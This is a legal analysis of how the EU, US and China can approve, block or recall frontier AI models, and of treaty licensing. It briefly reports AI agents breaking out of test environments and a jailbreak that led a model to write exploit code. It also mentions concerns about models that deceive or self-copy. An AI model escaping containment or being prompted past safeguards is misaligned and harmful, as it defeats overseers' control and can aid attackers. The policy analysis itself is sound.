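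The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure for evaluating a model. The Commission can demand access to the model's weights, its source code and the servers that host it, along with every level of access that the company gives its own employees. It can also make the company switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators are doing, which makes it harder for the developer to adjust the model to pass the test. The Commission may appoint outside experts, and has to consider any contracts they had with AI providers in the previous 12 months.

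Article 93 lets the Commission take a model off the market. The Commission can request risk mitigation only after an evaluation, but the article states no such condition for withdrawal or recall, which are more drastic. A company would certainly argue in court that the Commission should have evaluated the model and tried a milder measure first. The company would have a decent chance of winning, because proportionality is a general principle of EU law.

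"Request" is weaker than "order", but the fines in Article 101 make up for most of the difference. A provider that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. With a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. A very rich developer could in theory pay the fine and carry on. Periodic penalty payments would accumulate until the company complied, but Article 101 mentions them only when explaining how to set the amount of a fine. The sentence that grants the power refers only to fines.

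The Commission has a second way to act when a company builds a product on its own model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives the AI Office exclusive supervision of most such products. It also gives the office the powers of a market surveillance authority over them, like those of a national agency that orders unsafe toys off the shelves. The office could therefore act against a product that broke the rules if action against the model proved too slow.

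Companies have a fair amount of protection. The AI Office may begin with a "structured dialogue", and if the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding and close the matter. In Springlex's copy of the Act, a recital extends to model providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's market surveillance regulation. These include the right to be given reasons for a decision and, unless the matter is urgent, at least ten working days to comment before it is made. Before fining a company, the Commission must send its preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a written reply and open its file to the company's lawyers and experts, subject to confidentiality. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

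### Blocking a release in an emergency

The implementing regulation, in force since August 10, also contains the closest thing in EU law to a veto over a frontier model. Under Article 5(3), the Commission may order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, "including preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". The case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission must also make a prima facie finding that the provider has infringed the Act, meaning that the evidence points to an infringement at first sight, without a full investigation.

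The Commission could use this power the day before a launch. Suppose a developer announces a release for Friday, and on Wednesday a whistleblower sends the AI Office evidence that the company skipped its tests for biological weapons. The Commission could prohibit the release on Thursday. No official in California, New York or Illinois can stop a model on safety grounds before its release.

The order might not survive in court. The Commission adopted the implementing regulation under two provisions of the Act that let it lay down "detailed arrangements" for evaluations and fines and "procedural safeguards" for companies. A power to block a product is not obviously either of these. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model and that interim measures only let it do so sooner. But a company could also point out that Article 101 doesn't list disobeying an interim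 order as a separate ground for a fine.

Even with interim measures, the Commission has the power to suspend models but not to license them. A developer that hears nothing from the Commission may lawfully release its model, so the Act doesn't meet the first two conditions of the four-part test.

To act, the Commission must also either show urgency and an apparent infringement or justify a request under Article 93. That is hardest for the most novel models, because the developer knows far more about them than the Commission does. All these powers concern the EU market, so a developer that withdrew a model from the EU could still train it, use it internally and sell it in the United States.

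### Enforcement so far

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. Mätzler was well placed to know because his firm represents model providers in the EU.

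Some requests concerned safety, security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission hasn't named the recipients, but Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. More than 30 companies received separate requests about copyright and training data, according to Mondaq. These companies had not published the required summaries or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

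Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". The title is somewhat misleading. A company may leave a simple request about an AI system unanswered, but under Article 91 the provider of a general-purpose model "shall supply" the information, and Article 101 allows a fine if it doesn't.

Public pressure grew after OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments. On September 11, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". According to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), he added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models. The Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with particular incidents. It is also building secure environments where it can test models itself, according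 to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

By early December, the Commission does not appear to have requested the withdrawal of a model, issued an interim order or imposed a fine under the model rules. The AI Office considers informal technical dialogue its "first tool of choice", as the Commission puts it in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, and keeps the formal powers for cases where dialogue isn't enough. Four months is too short to conclude that it would never use them. The Commission has also been recruiting experts. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, now support the AI Office.

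### The approval rules already in the Act

The same Act does require approval for some much less powerful AI. Its rules on "high-risk" systems cover uses such as recruitment, credit scoring, border control and safety components in machines. Before selling such a system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on data quality, accuracy and human oversight.

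Who assesses a system depends on its type. Under Article 43, providers of systems for most of the listed uses assess and certify their own systems. Some biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, need an outside assessor if no official European standards exist or the provider hasn't fully applied them. A system built into a regulated product follows that product's procedure, so AI in many medical devices will also need an outside assessor.

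The outside assessor is usually a notified body, a private organization that a national authority has designated and supervises. It can refuse a certificate, giving its reasons, and can later suspend, restrict or withdraw one. Certificates expire after four or five years, depending on the type of system, unless the assessor renews them. A provider that substantially modifies its system needs a new assessment. This process meets the four-part test, except that a private body often makes the decision instead of an official.

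The Digital Omnibus makes the Commission responsible for pre-market conformity assessment of systems that the AI Office supervises and for which the law requires an outside assessment. A company that built a face-recognition product on its own general-purpose model might therefore need a decision from the Commission before it could sell the product, though it could release the underlying model without one.

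The Omnibus postponed these rules to December 2027 for most high-risk systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. One reason for the delay, according to the Omnibus, was that standards and national assessment arrangements were late. A licensing regime for frontier models would have the same problem, and it would probably be worse, because experts agree even less about how to test those models.

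Article 60 of the Act also requires a company to get approval from the national market surveillance authority before testing a high-risk system on real people in real-world conditions outside a supervised "sandbox". The company must submit a plan, and the authority has to approve both the plan and the test. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the company may treat both as approved, unless national law rules out tacit approval. The test may last up to six months, with one extension of up to six more, and the authority can suspend or end it.

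This is a license with a deadline for the official. Tacit approval protects companies from a slow authority, but it also lets a test go ahead when nobody has read the plan. That may be a sensible tradeoff for a recruitment tool tested on consenting volunteers. Refusal or an automatic extension would probably be a better default after 30 days of silence if the model might help someone make a weapon.

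The comparison is useful to anyone drafting a frontier license because European legislators have already accepted prior approval in this Act. But they tied approval to a system's use, since they could say in advance what a face-recognition product or a hiring tool would do, whereas a general-purpose model has no single use to assess.

### Could the EU legislate for a license?

The EU would have to amend the Act to require a license. The Commission would have to propose the amendment, and the Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, would have to agree to it. The usual legal basis for such laws is Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), which lets the EU harmonize national laws so that the internal market works. The AI Act is based on Article 114 and Article 16, which covers data protection, while the Omnibus is based on Article 114 alone.

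Article 114 is broad but has limits. In the first Tobacco Advertising case, in 2000, the Court of Justice annulled a directive because the article doesn't give the EU a general power to regulate the market. A law based on it must genuinely remove obstacles to trade or distortions of competition, or prevent ones that are likely to emerge. A license to *release* models would fit this test well. If France required approval and Ireland didn't, developers would face a divided market, and a single European procedure would fix that.

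A license to *train* them would be harder to justify, because a company might train a model for its own use and never sell it, which would weaken the connection with trade. Legislators could argue that national restrictions on training would push developers from one member state to another and distort competition. They could also draw on the EU's directive on the contained use of genetically modified micro-organisms, which requires an authority's consent before the riskiest laboratory work, whether or not a product results. But that directive rests on the EU's environmental powers, which include protecting human health, and it is uncertain whether those powers would cover AI.

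A member state probably couldn't solve the problem by licensing developers on its own. According to Recital 1 of the Act, in DATUREX's copy, the regulation prevents member states from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI systems unless it explicitly authorizes them to. The Commission also has exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. If a treaty required its parties to license frontier development, a country such as Germany might therefore be unable to comply until the EU changed its law.

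### Proportionality under the Charter

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to conduct a business (Article 16), freedom of expression (Article 11) and scientific research (Article 13). Requiring a license would restrict at least the freedom to conduct a business, and requiring one for training would also restrict scientific research. Article 52 permits restrictions that are provided for by law, respect the essence of the right, and are necessary and proportionate to a genuine public interest.

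Legislators recently made this case in the Omnibus, which bans AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent. They defend the ban in recital 14 as "closely tailored". It covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people, and providers of systems not meant to produce such images have to take only reasonable and adequate precautions. Legislators would need a similar argument for a frontier license's threshold, its deadlines and the risks that would let an official refuse a license.

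If the Act already lets the Commission block a release in an emergency and withdraw a model afterward, opponents could reasonably argue that these milder powers make a license unnecessary. Supporters would have to show where those powers fail. Their best examples are a model with downloadable weights, and the theft or escape of a model during training. Their argument is weaker for a model that runs only on the company's servers, although such a model might still cause a catastrophe within a day.

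The Court of Justice has generally given EU legislators wide discretion in complex technical fields, and it lets them take precautions before science has settled the size of a risk. In *Alliance for Natural Health* (2005), it upheld a law, also based on the internal market power, that allowed only pre-approved vitamins and minerals in food supplements. But the Court attached conditions to the approval procedure. Companies must be able to find and use it, it must end within a reasonable time, officials may refuse only after a full assessment of the risk, and a refused applicant must be able to go to court. A frontier license would have a fair chance of surviving a legal challenge if it met these conditions, but not if officials could delay a decision indefinitely.

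### Research, internal use and national security

Requiring approval before training would mean changing the Act's exclusions. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The definition of a general-purpose model repeats this exclusion, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains. Article 2(6) also exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, according to gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7 general purpose AI models* (2024).

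These exclusions fit poorly with the duty to notify before training is complete. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that providers must notify when they are *developing* a model with systemic risk. That makes sense for a company that plans to sell the model, since the Commission needs time to prepare. It is less clear that the Commission could evaluate or restrict an unreleased model. This matters in practice because one of the two OpenAI models in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased.

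Some internal use also falls outside the Act. Under recital 97, the model duties shouldn't apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A developer that used a model only to help design the next one could try to rely on this recital.

The last sentence of Article 2(8) removes real-world testing from the research exclusion. The amendment could do the same for training runs above a stated number of operations, while keeping the exclusion for ordinary university research. It would also have to deal with models trained abroad. The EU can't license a data center in Texas, but it could refuse market access to a model unless its developer had followed an equivalent procedure during training. Medicines law similarly requires clinical trials conducted outside the EU to meet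 equivalent ethical standards if a company wants to rely on them.

National security is harder to draft around. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union leaves it as the sole responsibility of each member state, and the AI Act accordingly exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. But a private developer doesn't fall outside EU law just because its model has security implications. In *Privacy International* (2020), the Court of Justice held that EU law still applied when a state ordered phone and internet companies to hand data to its intelligence agencies. So the EU could probably require a commercial developer to get a license because its model might help terrorists. It couldn't require the French defense ministry to get one, so a treaty covering military development would need separate national laws.

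### Who would decide

EU constitutional law limits the discretion that legislators can give a specialized agency. The rule comes from *Meroni* (1958), a case about Belgian private-law bodies that ran a scrap metal subsidy scheme. The Court of Justice held that a European institution could delegate clearly defined executive powers, subject to strict review, but not a wide discretion that amounted to making policy. Deciding whether a new model's benefits justify a small chance of disaster looks very much like making policy.

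The Court has since relaxed the rule. In 2014, it allowed the European Securities and Markets Authority to ban short selling in emergencies, because the legislation set precise conditions. An AI agency could probably refuse a license under similarly precise conditions, for instance if a model failed a specified test. A refusal based on a standard like "unacceptable risk" would be harder to defend. Letting private assessors refuse licenses would be harder still to defend, since they resemble the bodies in *Meroni* more closely than a public agency does.

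The AI Office avoids most of this difficulty because it is part of the Commission rather than a separate agency. The Commission could make the licensing decision itself on the AI Office's advice.

EU medicines law already divides the work in this way. For many new drugs, including most biotechnology products and new cancer treatments, a company needs a central authorization before it can sell anywhere in the EU. The procedure under the 2004 medicines regulation has these main steps:

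1. The company applies to the European Medicines Agency with its evidence on quality, safety and efficacy.
2. A committee of national experts at the agency assesses the evidence and gives an opinion within 210 days, not counting pauses while the company answers questions.
3. The Commission drafts a decision. If it departs from the opinion, it must explain why in detail.
4. A committee of member state representatives votes on the draft, and the Commission then adopts the decision, which is valid throughout the EU.

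The Commission usually follows the scientists' advice, but it is legally responsible for the decision, which keeps the arrangement within the limits set by *Meroni*. It can attach conditions, such as further studies, and can suspend or revoke the authorization if new evidence emerges. Companies can challenge a refusal in the EU courts.

For frontier models, the AI Office could run the tests, the scientific panel could give the opinion and the Commission could decide after a vote by the existing committee of member states on AI. The analogy with drug approval is weakest on evidence. Clinical trials can measure whether a drug helps patients in its defined use, but a model has countless uses, and testers who find no dangerous ability may have missed one because they didn't know how to bring it out. Seven months is also a long time in an industry where a model can lose its lead in weeks.

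Medicines law separates development from sale too. Member states authorize clinical trials, coordinating their assessment when a trial covers several countries, and the Commission grants centralized marketing authorizations. Likewise, a national authority where the data center is located could license training. But central control would be safer if governments feared that one of them would approve everything to attract investment.

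### Joining a treaty

The EU can itself join a treaty on AI through the procedure in Article 218 TFEU. The Council authorizes negotiations, the Commission would normally conduct them, and the Council then decides whether to sign and conclude the treaty. The Parliament must consent if the treaty covers matters on which it legislates jointly with the Council, as it does under Article 114. The EU used this procedure to sign the Council of Europe's convention on AI in September 2024.

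Whether the member states would also have to join a licensing treaty depends on what it covers. Under Article 3(2) TFEU, the EU has exclusive competence to conclude an agreement that may affect its common rules or alter their scope. The AI Act's model rules would probably give it that competence over commercial models, but the member states would have to act themselves on military development. A treaty that covered both would most likely be a mixed agreement, which the EU and its member states join together and which each member state ratifies under its own constitution. Ratification can take years, and a single parliament can hold it up.

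Ratification wouldn't by itself give the AI Office the power to refuse models. A treaty binds the EU's institutions, but a general duty to license doesn't specify an authority, standard or appeal process, so the Parliament and the Council would still have to amend the Act. To settle doubts about competence earlier, a member state, the Parliament, the Council or the Commission may ask the Court of Justice under Article 218(11) whether a planned agreement is compatible with the EU treaties. If the Court finds that it isn't, the agreement can't enter into force for the EU unless the parties amend it or the member states revise the EU treaties.

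## Approval requirements already applied to AI models: US export controls and China's filing system

The European Commission can take a model off the market but doesn't appear to have used that power. The US government, which has no comparable AI law, achieved much the same result in June 2026 with export controls, and for more than two weeks the public couldn't use the most capable model Anthropic sold. China has made public chatbots pass a government review since 2023. The US and Chinese governments both exercised a power to refuse, although neither had a statute licensing AI models.

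### The executive order of June 2

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs several agencies to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models" within 60 days. The Director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using classified tests of their cyber abilities. These tests measure what a model can do, unlike the compute thresholds in the state laws, but a developer can't read them and has to ask the government whether its model is covered.

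Under the framework, a developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other trusted partners. The developer and the government may then choose those partners together. A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

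Section 3(c) of the order provides that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. An agency therefore can't cite the framework as its authority to require a license, but it could still find that authority in another law, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

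### The letter to Anthropic

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, both built on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defense.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of the researchers' report.

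At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from the Commerce Department. The department uses these letters to notify individual companies that they need a license for specified exports. Effective immediately, Anthropic needed a license before giving any foreign person access to either model, wherever that person was, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the letter didn't cover.

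Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. The company argued that such a narrow flaw shouldn't lead to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard across the industry would halt new releases. It later reported that every model it tested, including some much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit demonstration as Fable 5. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it named the models, so other researchers could try to repeat the test.

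On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter. It exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the letter didn't mention any change for Fable 5. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore returned first, for users the government had accepted, while Fable 5, the heavily guarded public version, remained unavailable.

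A third letter, on June 30, stated that a license was "no longer required" for either model, as quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic had made concessions in the meantime. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding work. The company also promised the government expanded early access to future models and their safeguards. According to a letter from Lutnick that Reuters saw and DW described, the restrictions ended after Anthropic agreed to proactively detect and address security risks, among other things. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", in a post quoted by Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic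 Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

"Approve" is the word an official would use about a license, and the bargaining resembled that for a conditional license, with permission following once the company had fixed the problem. The outcome was legally looser, however, because Commerce removed the license requirement altogether. If Anthropic breaks its promises, Commerce has no license to revoke and would have to send a new letter.

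### OpenAI's list of customers

On June 26, the day of the second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol and two smaller models to a limited group. OpenAI said it was starting, at the government's request, with "trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government", and that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default.

The company described the arrangement as voluntary. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that, in practice, the company shared names and the government gave feedback. The Next Web (2026) called it the first time an American company had launched a frontier model under a government-managed access list. Under the executive order, officials were to see a covered model early and help select partners, but the order didn't provide for the government to approve the customers of a model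 that was otherwise ready for sale.

No known legal order required OpenAI to wait, so the arrangement fails the first condition of the four-part test. But OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its best product overnight, so a request from the same administration must have been hard to refuse. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune that the government was turning existing powers into "effectively a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, called the regime informal and objected that it had no consistent rules. A company refused approval under such a system would have no published criteria to cite and no way to appeal.

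### The legal theory

Commerce has used is-informed letters fairly regularly to require licenses for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The letters let the department act quickly and privately against one risky transaction, and a public rule often follows. The letter to Anthropic was unusual because it covered every foreign person.

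It cited section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorizes interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies essential to national security. It also cited section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which lets Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tell a company that it needs a license when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

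Section 4817 is the better of the two for the government because it expressly mentions informing a person that a license is required. But it applies to technology that the government has identified through an interagency process that must include public notice and comment. A model released three days earlier is very unlikely to have been through that process, although Commerce could argue that it had identified a broader category that included the model.

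Section 744.22 only partly fits the facts. A model that finds unknown software flaws would clearly be useful to a foreign intelligence service, and Mayer Brown accepts that the public record supports such a concern. But the section covers particular countries and military-intelligence uses, so it does not seem to justify requiring a license for, for example, a dentist in Toronto who uses Fable 5 to write letters.

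Even if one of these provisions applies, the government must also show that letting someone use a model is an export. Export law covers some transfers that never cross a border. If a company in Texas hands controlled technology to an Indian engineer in its office, this counts as an export to India under the regulations, known as a "deemed export". A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. On the government's theory, the model is the technology, and Anthropic releases it whenever a foreign person sends a prompt and gets an answer.

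### The objections

Lawyers have disputed both halves of that theory. The export statute defines technology as information, such as the drawings for a missile part, that is necessary for the development, production or use of something else. The letter didn't identify what the Claude models were necessary for. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. A Biden-era rule had extended controls to certain weights, but in May 2025 the Trump administration stopped enforcing the rule and announced that it would rescind it.

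The objection about "release" is probably stronger. Someone who uses Fable 5 never sees its weights, architecture or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that briefly seeing an item isn't necessarily a release, and that merely potential access isn't one, because neither need reveal the underlying technology. In advisory opinions on cloud computing from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS likewise treated remote use of software as a service rather than an export, as long as the customer didn't receive the technology or source code. Companies have relied for years on these opinions, which were still on the BIS website in June 2026.

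The government's best counterargument is distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a copy on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this to its models. If people can copy a model's abilities from its answers, giving them access starts to look like slowly releasing the model.

Harvard Law Review replies with a comparison to ordinary software. The deemed export rule excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a determined engineer can reverse-engineer the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distilling a model shouldn't make a chat with it a deemed export. The reply is persuasive about the current regulations but less persuasive as policy, since distillation may be much cheaper than reverse engineering, and a government worried about it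 could reasonably want new rules.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested that each answer might instead count as technology if it contained information necessary to make a controlled item. This avoids the problem with "release", because the user plainly receives the answer. But it would justify controlling only those answers, and the letter required a license for the models as a whole.

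Mayer Brown also cites the Remote Access Security Act, a bill pending in Congress when the controls ended, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. The bill suggests that its supporters think BIS lacks this power now, but courts give such evidence little weight because legislators sometimes introduce bills to confirm a power an agency already has. Passing the bill would settle whether BIS can regulate remote access, but Commerce would still have to show that the model was a controlled item and explain why the control should apply to friendly countries.

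Commerce could do the same thing through a more regular process. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a control under 0Y521, a holding category in its regulations for items that have no classification yet. Developers would then know which technical features trigger a license requirement, and the same rule would apply to all of them. Because this would still be an export control, a purely domestic release restricted to US citizens and permanent residents would need no license.

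### Legion's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a customer, was the first company to challenge the letter in court. The American startup, which builds software for litigators, sued on June 23 in the federal court in Washington to have the directive set aside and its enforcement blocked. Some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. Legion claimed that losing Fable 5 had done it "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*.

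According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), the complaint argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act. The complaint also cited sanctions law's protection for "informational materials", which is related to the free speech limits on licensing.

Legion dropped *Legion LegalTech v. United States* after access returned. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No court decided that question. Commerce could send a similar letter to another developer, whose lawyers would have good arguments but no precedent to cite.

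Courts may be slow to set a precedent because the company with the most at stake is usually negotiating with the officials it would have to sue, and a short-lived control can end before a judge rules on the merits. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts decisions under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the chapter on judicial review. A challenger therefore has to argue that Commerce exceeded its statutory authority or violated the Constitution, and can't rely on the usual claim that an agency acted arbitrarily.

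### How near the June letter came to a license

For foreign users, the letter meets the first condition of the four-part test because giving them access without permission was unlawful, and export violations can carry criminal penalties. It meets the third because Commerce could refuse permission on national security grounds, and the fourth because BIS can revoke or suspend an export license after granting it.

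The second condition, an individual decision beforehand, is less straightforward. Fable 5 had already been on sale for three days when the letter came, so the letter's immediate effect was a recall. From that evening, though, it also acted as a license requirement, because Anthropic needed a decision in its favor before any foreigner could use the models again.

The government had not published a standard for models to meet. Anthropic didn't know at first exactly what had alarmed the government, let alone what would satisfy it. Other developers couldn't tell whether their own models would pass, since Anthropic claimed those models could do the same things. Just Security reported speculation that the government had singled Anthropic out, because the Department of War had designated it a supply chain risk in February. Without a published standard, outsiders had no good way to tell whether the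 company had been treated unfairly.

The letter also controlled access, not training. Anthropic could still train a more powerful model that weekend and let its American staff use it. The rule on foreign employees did restrict use inside the company, and could have seriously slowed a laboratory with many foreign researchers, but Commerce lifted it for Mythos 5 after two weeks.

### China's filing rule

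China has published the rule and tests for its filing system. The rule is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, issued with six other government bodies in July 2023. It took effect that August.

Article 17 applies to services with "public opinion attributes" or the capacity for social mobilization. This wording comes from earlier internet rules and is broad enough to cover most public chatbots. Providers of these services must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities under China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms.

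Under those older rules, a provider files within ten working days after its service starts, so they don't read like a licensing law. The authority must record a complete filing within 30 working days. On paper this is slightly weaker than New York's rule, which requires the filing first. The first draft of the Interim Measures, from April 2023, would have required providers to submit a security assessment before offering a service to the public, but the final version dropped that wording.

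In practice, the CAC reviews a large model before its public release. The provider applies through the CAC's office in its province, submitting its security assessment, data labeling rules, list of blocked keywords and test questions. The provincial office examines the material and the model, then passes the case to the CAC in Beijing. Baidu offered its chatbot Ernie Bot as a limited trial from March 2023 and opened it to everyone on August 31, when the first group of companies was approved. Developers told the Financial Times in 2024 that officials put batches of questions to their models. An employee of one company said it failed the first time without a clear reason and passed the second time, after a process that took months.

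Officials can send a model back because its answers are bad, so the review is more than registration. It is probably still called a "filing" because the Administrative Licensing Law doesn't let ministries create new licenses through their own rules. A new license generally requires a law or a regulation from the State Council, China's cabinet. The Interim Measures are ministry rules, and their Article 23 separately says that a provider must obtain a license where a law or administrative regulation requires one. Calling the review a filing let the CAC introduce it without going to a higher body.

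### What the Chinese review tests

In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee published the Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Services, which set out what an assessment should contain. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, succeeded it in November 2025 and follows the same general approach. The provider can do the assessment itself or hire someone else.

The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", such as incitement to subvert state power. The others are discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive uses such as medical information. The provider must then meet numerical targets:

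- In a check of at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data, at least 96% must be acceptable.
- The provider must write at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. When it puts at least 1,000 of them to the model, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
- The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse.
- It may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of questions that it ought to answer. These include questions about China's political system, history and culture, so a developer can't pass by making its model silent on anything sensitive.

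These criteria are clearer than the ones Anthropic got in June. They are also easier to measure than catastrophic risk, because a reviewer can read an answer and decide whether it is acceptable, while judging whether a model could help make a weapon is much harder. The provider can train its model to do well on the kinds of question it expects, and officials can reduce this problem, but not remove it, by adding their own questions.

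The CAC publishes lists of the services that have completed the process. There were 302 at the end of 2024, of which 238 had filed that year, and 346 by the end of March 2025. The total has grown since then. Developers that build an app on an already reviewed model can use an easier process and register with their local CAC office. By the end of 2024, 105 had done so. Since 2024, services have had to display the name and filing number of the model they use.

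The CAC's lists include only approvals. It doesn't publish how many applications it turned down or how many companies gave up, so it is difficult to judge how strict the review is. The hundreds of approvals do show that a government can run prior review on a large scale without stopping its AI industry. But that isn't much evidence about a frontier license, which would cover far fewer models and require harder assessments of each.

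### What the Chinese review leaves out

Article 2 of the Interim Measures excludes companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A Chinese laboratory can therefore train a model of any size and use it internally without filing under these rules. A company that sells only to foreign customers isn't offering a service to the Chinese public either. It is less clear whether the rules apply to a developer that only publishes its weights for download, since they cover services and it may not be providing one.

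The assessment hardly covers catastrophic risk. The 2024 document urged providers to watch for long-term dangers, including models that deceive people or copy themselves, and for misuse in making malware or biological and chemical weapons. But it attached no test questions or pass marks to that advice, so a model could pass without anyone testing for these dangers. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang has argued that China's approach to AI has been strategically lenient toward its companies. That seems right for catastrophic risk, even though China strictly controls chatbots' answers about politics.

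For a public launch, the Chinese review meets the four-part test in substance. In practice, a provider can't launch without completing it, and officials examine each model and can reject it because of its answers. Under Article 21, the authorities can also order a provider to suspend a service if it refuses to correct a violation or the violation is serious, which has the effect of revoking approval. The first condition is the least clearly met because the published rules don't plainly make it unlawful to launch before the filing is complete.

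If China joined a treaty that required states to license frontier AI, it could reasonably claim to already have the officials, the application procedure and several years of experience. It would still have to make the decision earlier, at the training stage, extend it to models that are never released to the public, and give reviewers grounds to refuse a model that answers all political questions as required but can help design a pathogen.

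## What a treaty duty to license would demand, and whether disclosure laws would meet it

No treaty in force requires a government to license AI development. The closest thing to a general AI treaty is the Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention, which the EU and the United States have both signed, but its requirements are much weaker. Governments must keep their own use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also address risks from private companies, but can choose how. Under Article 16, they must require testing before first use "where appropriate" and assess whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. A government could make that assessment, ban nothing and still comply. Article 3 also excludes most research and development on systems that aren't yet available for use, so the convention probably doesn't cover the training of a new model.

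Scholefield, Martin and Barten found in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) that many international AI initiatives relied on voluntary commitments or broadly defined principles. A treaty duty to license exists only in proposals so far. The best evidence of how governments would interpret one comes from older treaties on reactors, spacecraft and chemicals, some of which they have interpreted very leniently.

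### From a promise between governments to a rule for companies

A treaty binds the states that join it, not their companies. If the United States promised by treaty to license frontier AI and OpenAI then trained a model without permission, OpenAI would have broken the law only if an American statute or regulation required that permission. Governments therefore pass implementing legislation, which turns a treaty duty into rules for companies, with penalties and an office to apply them.

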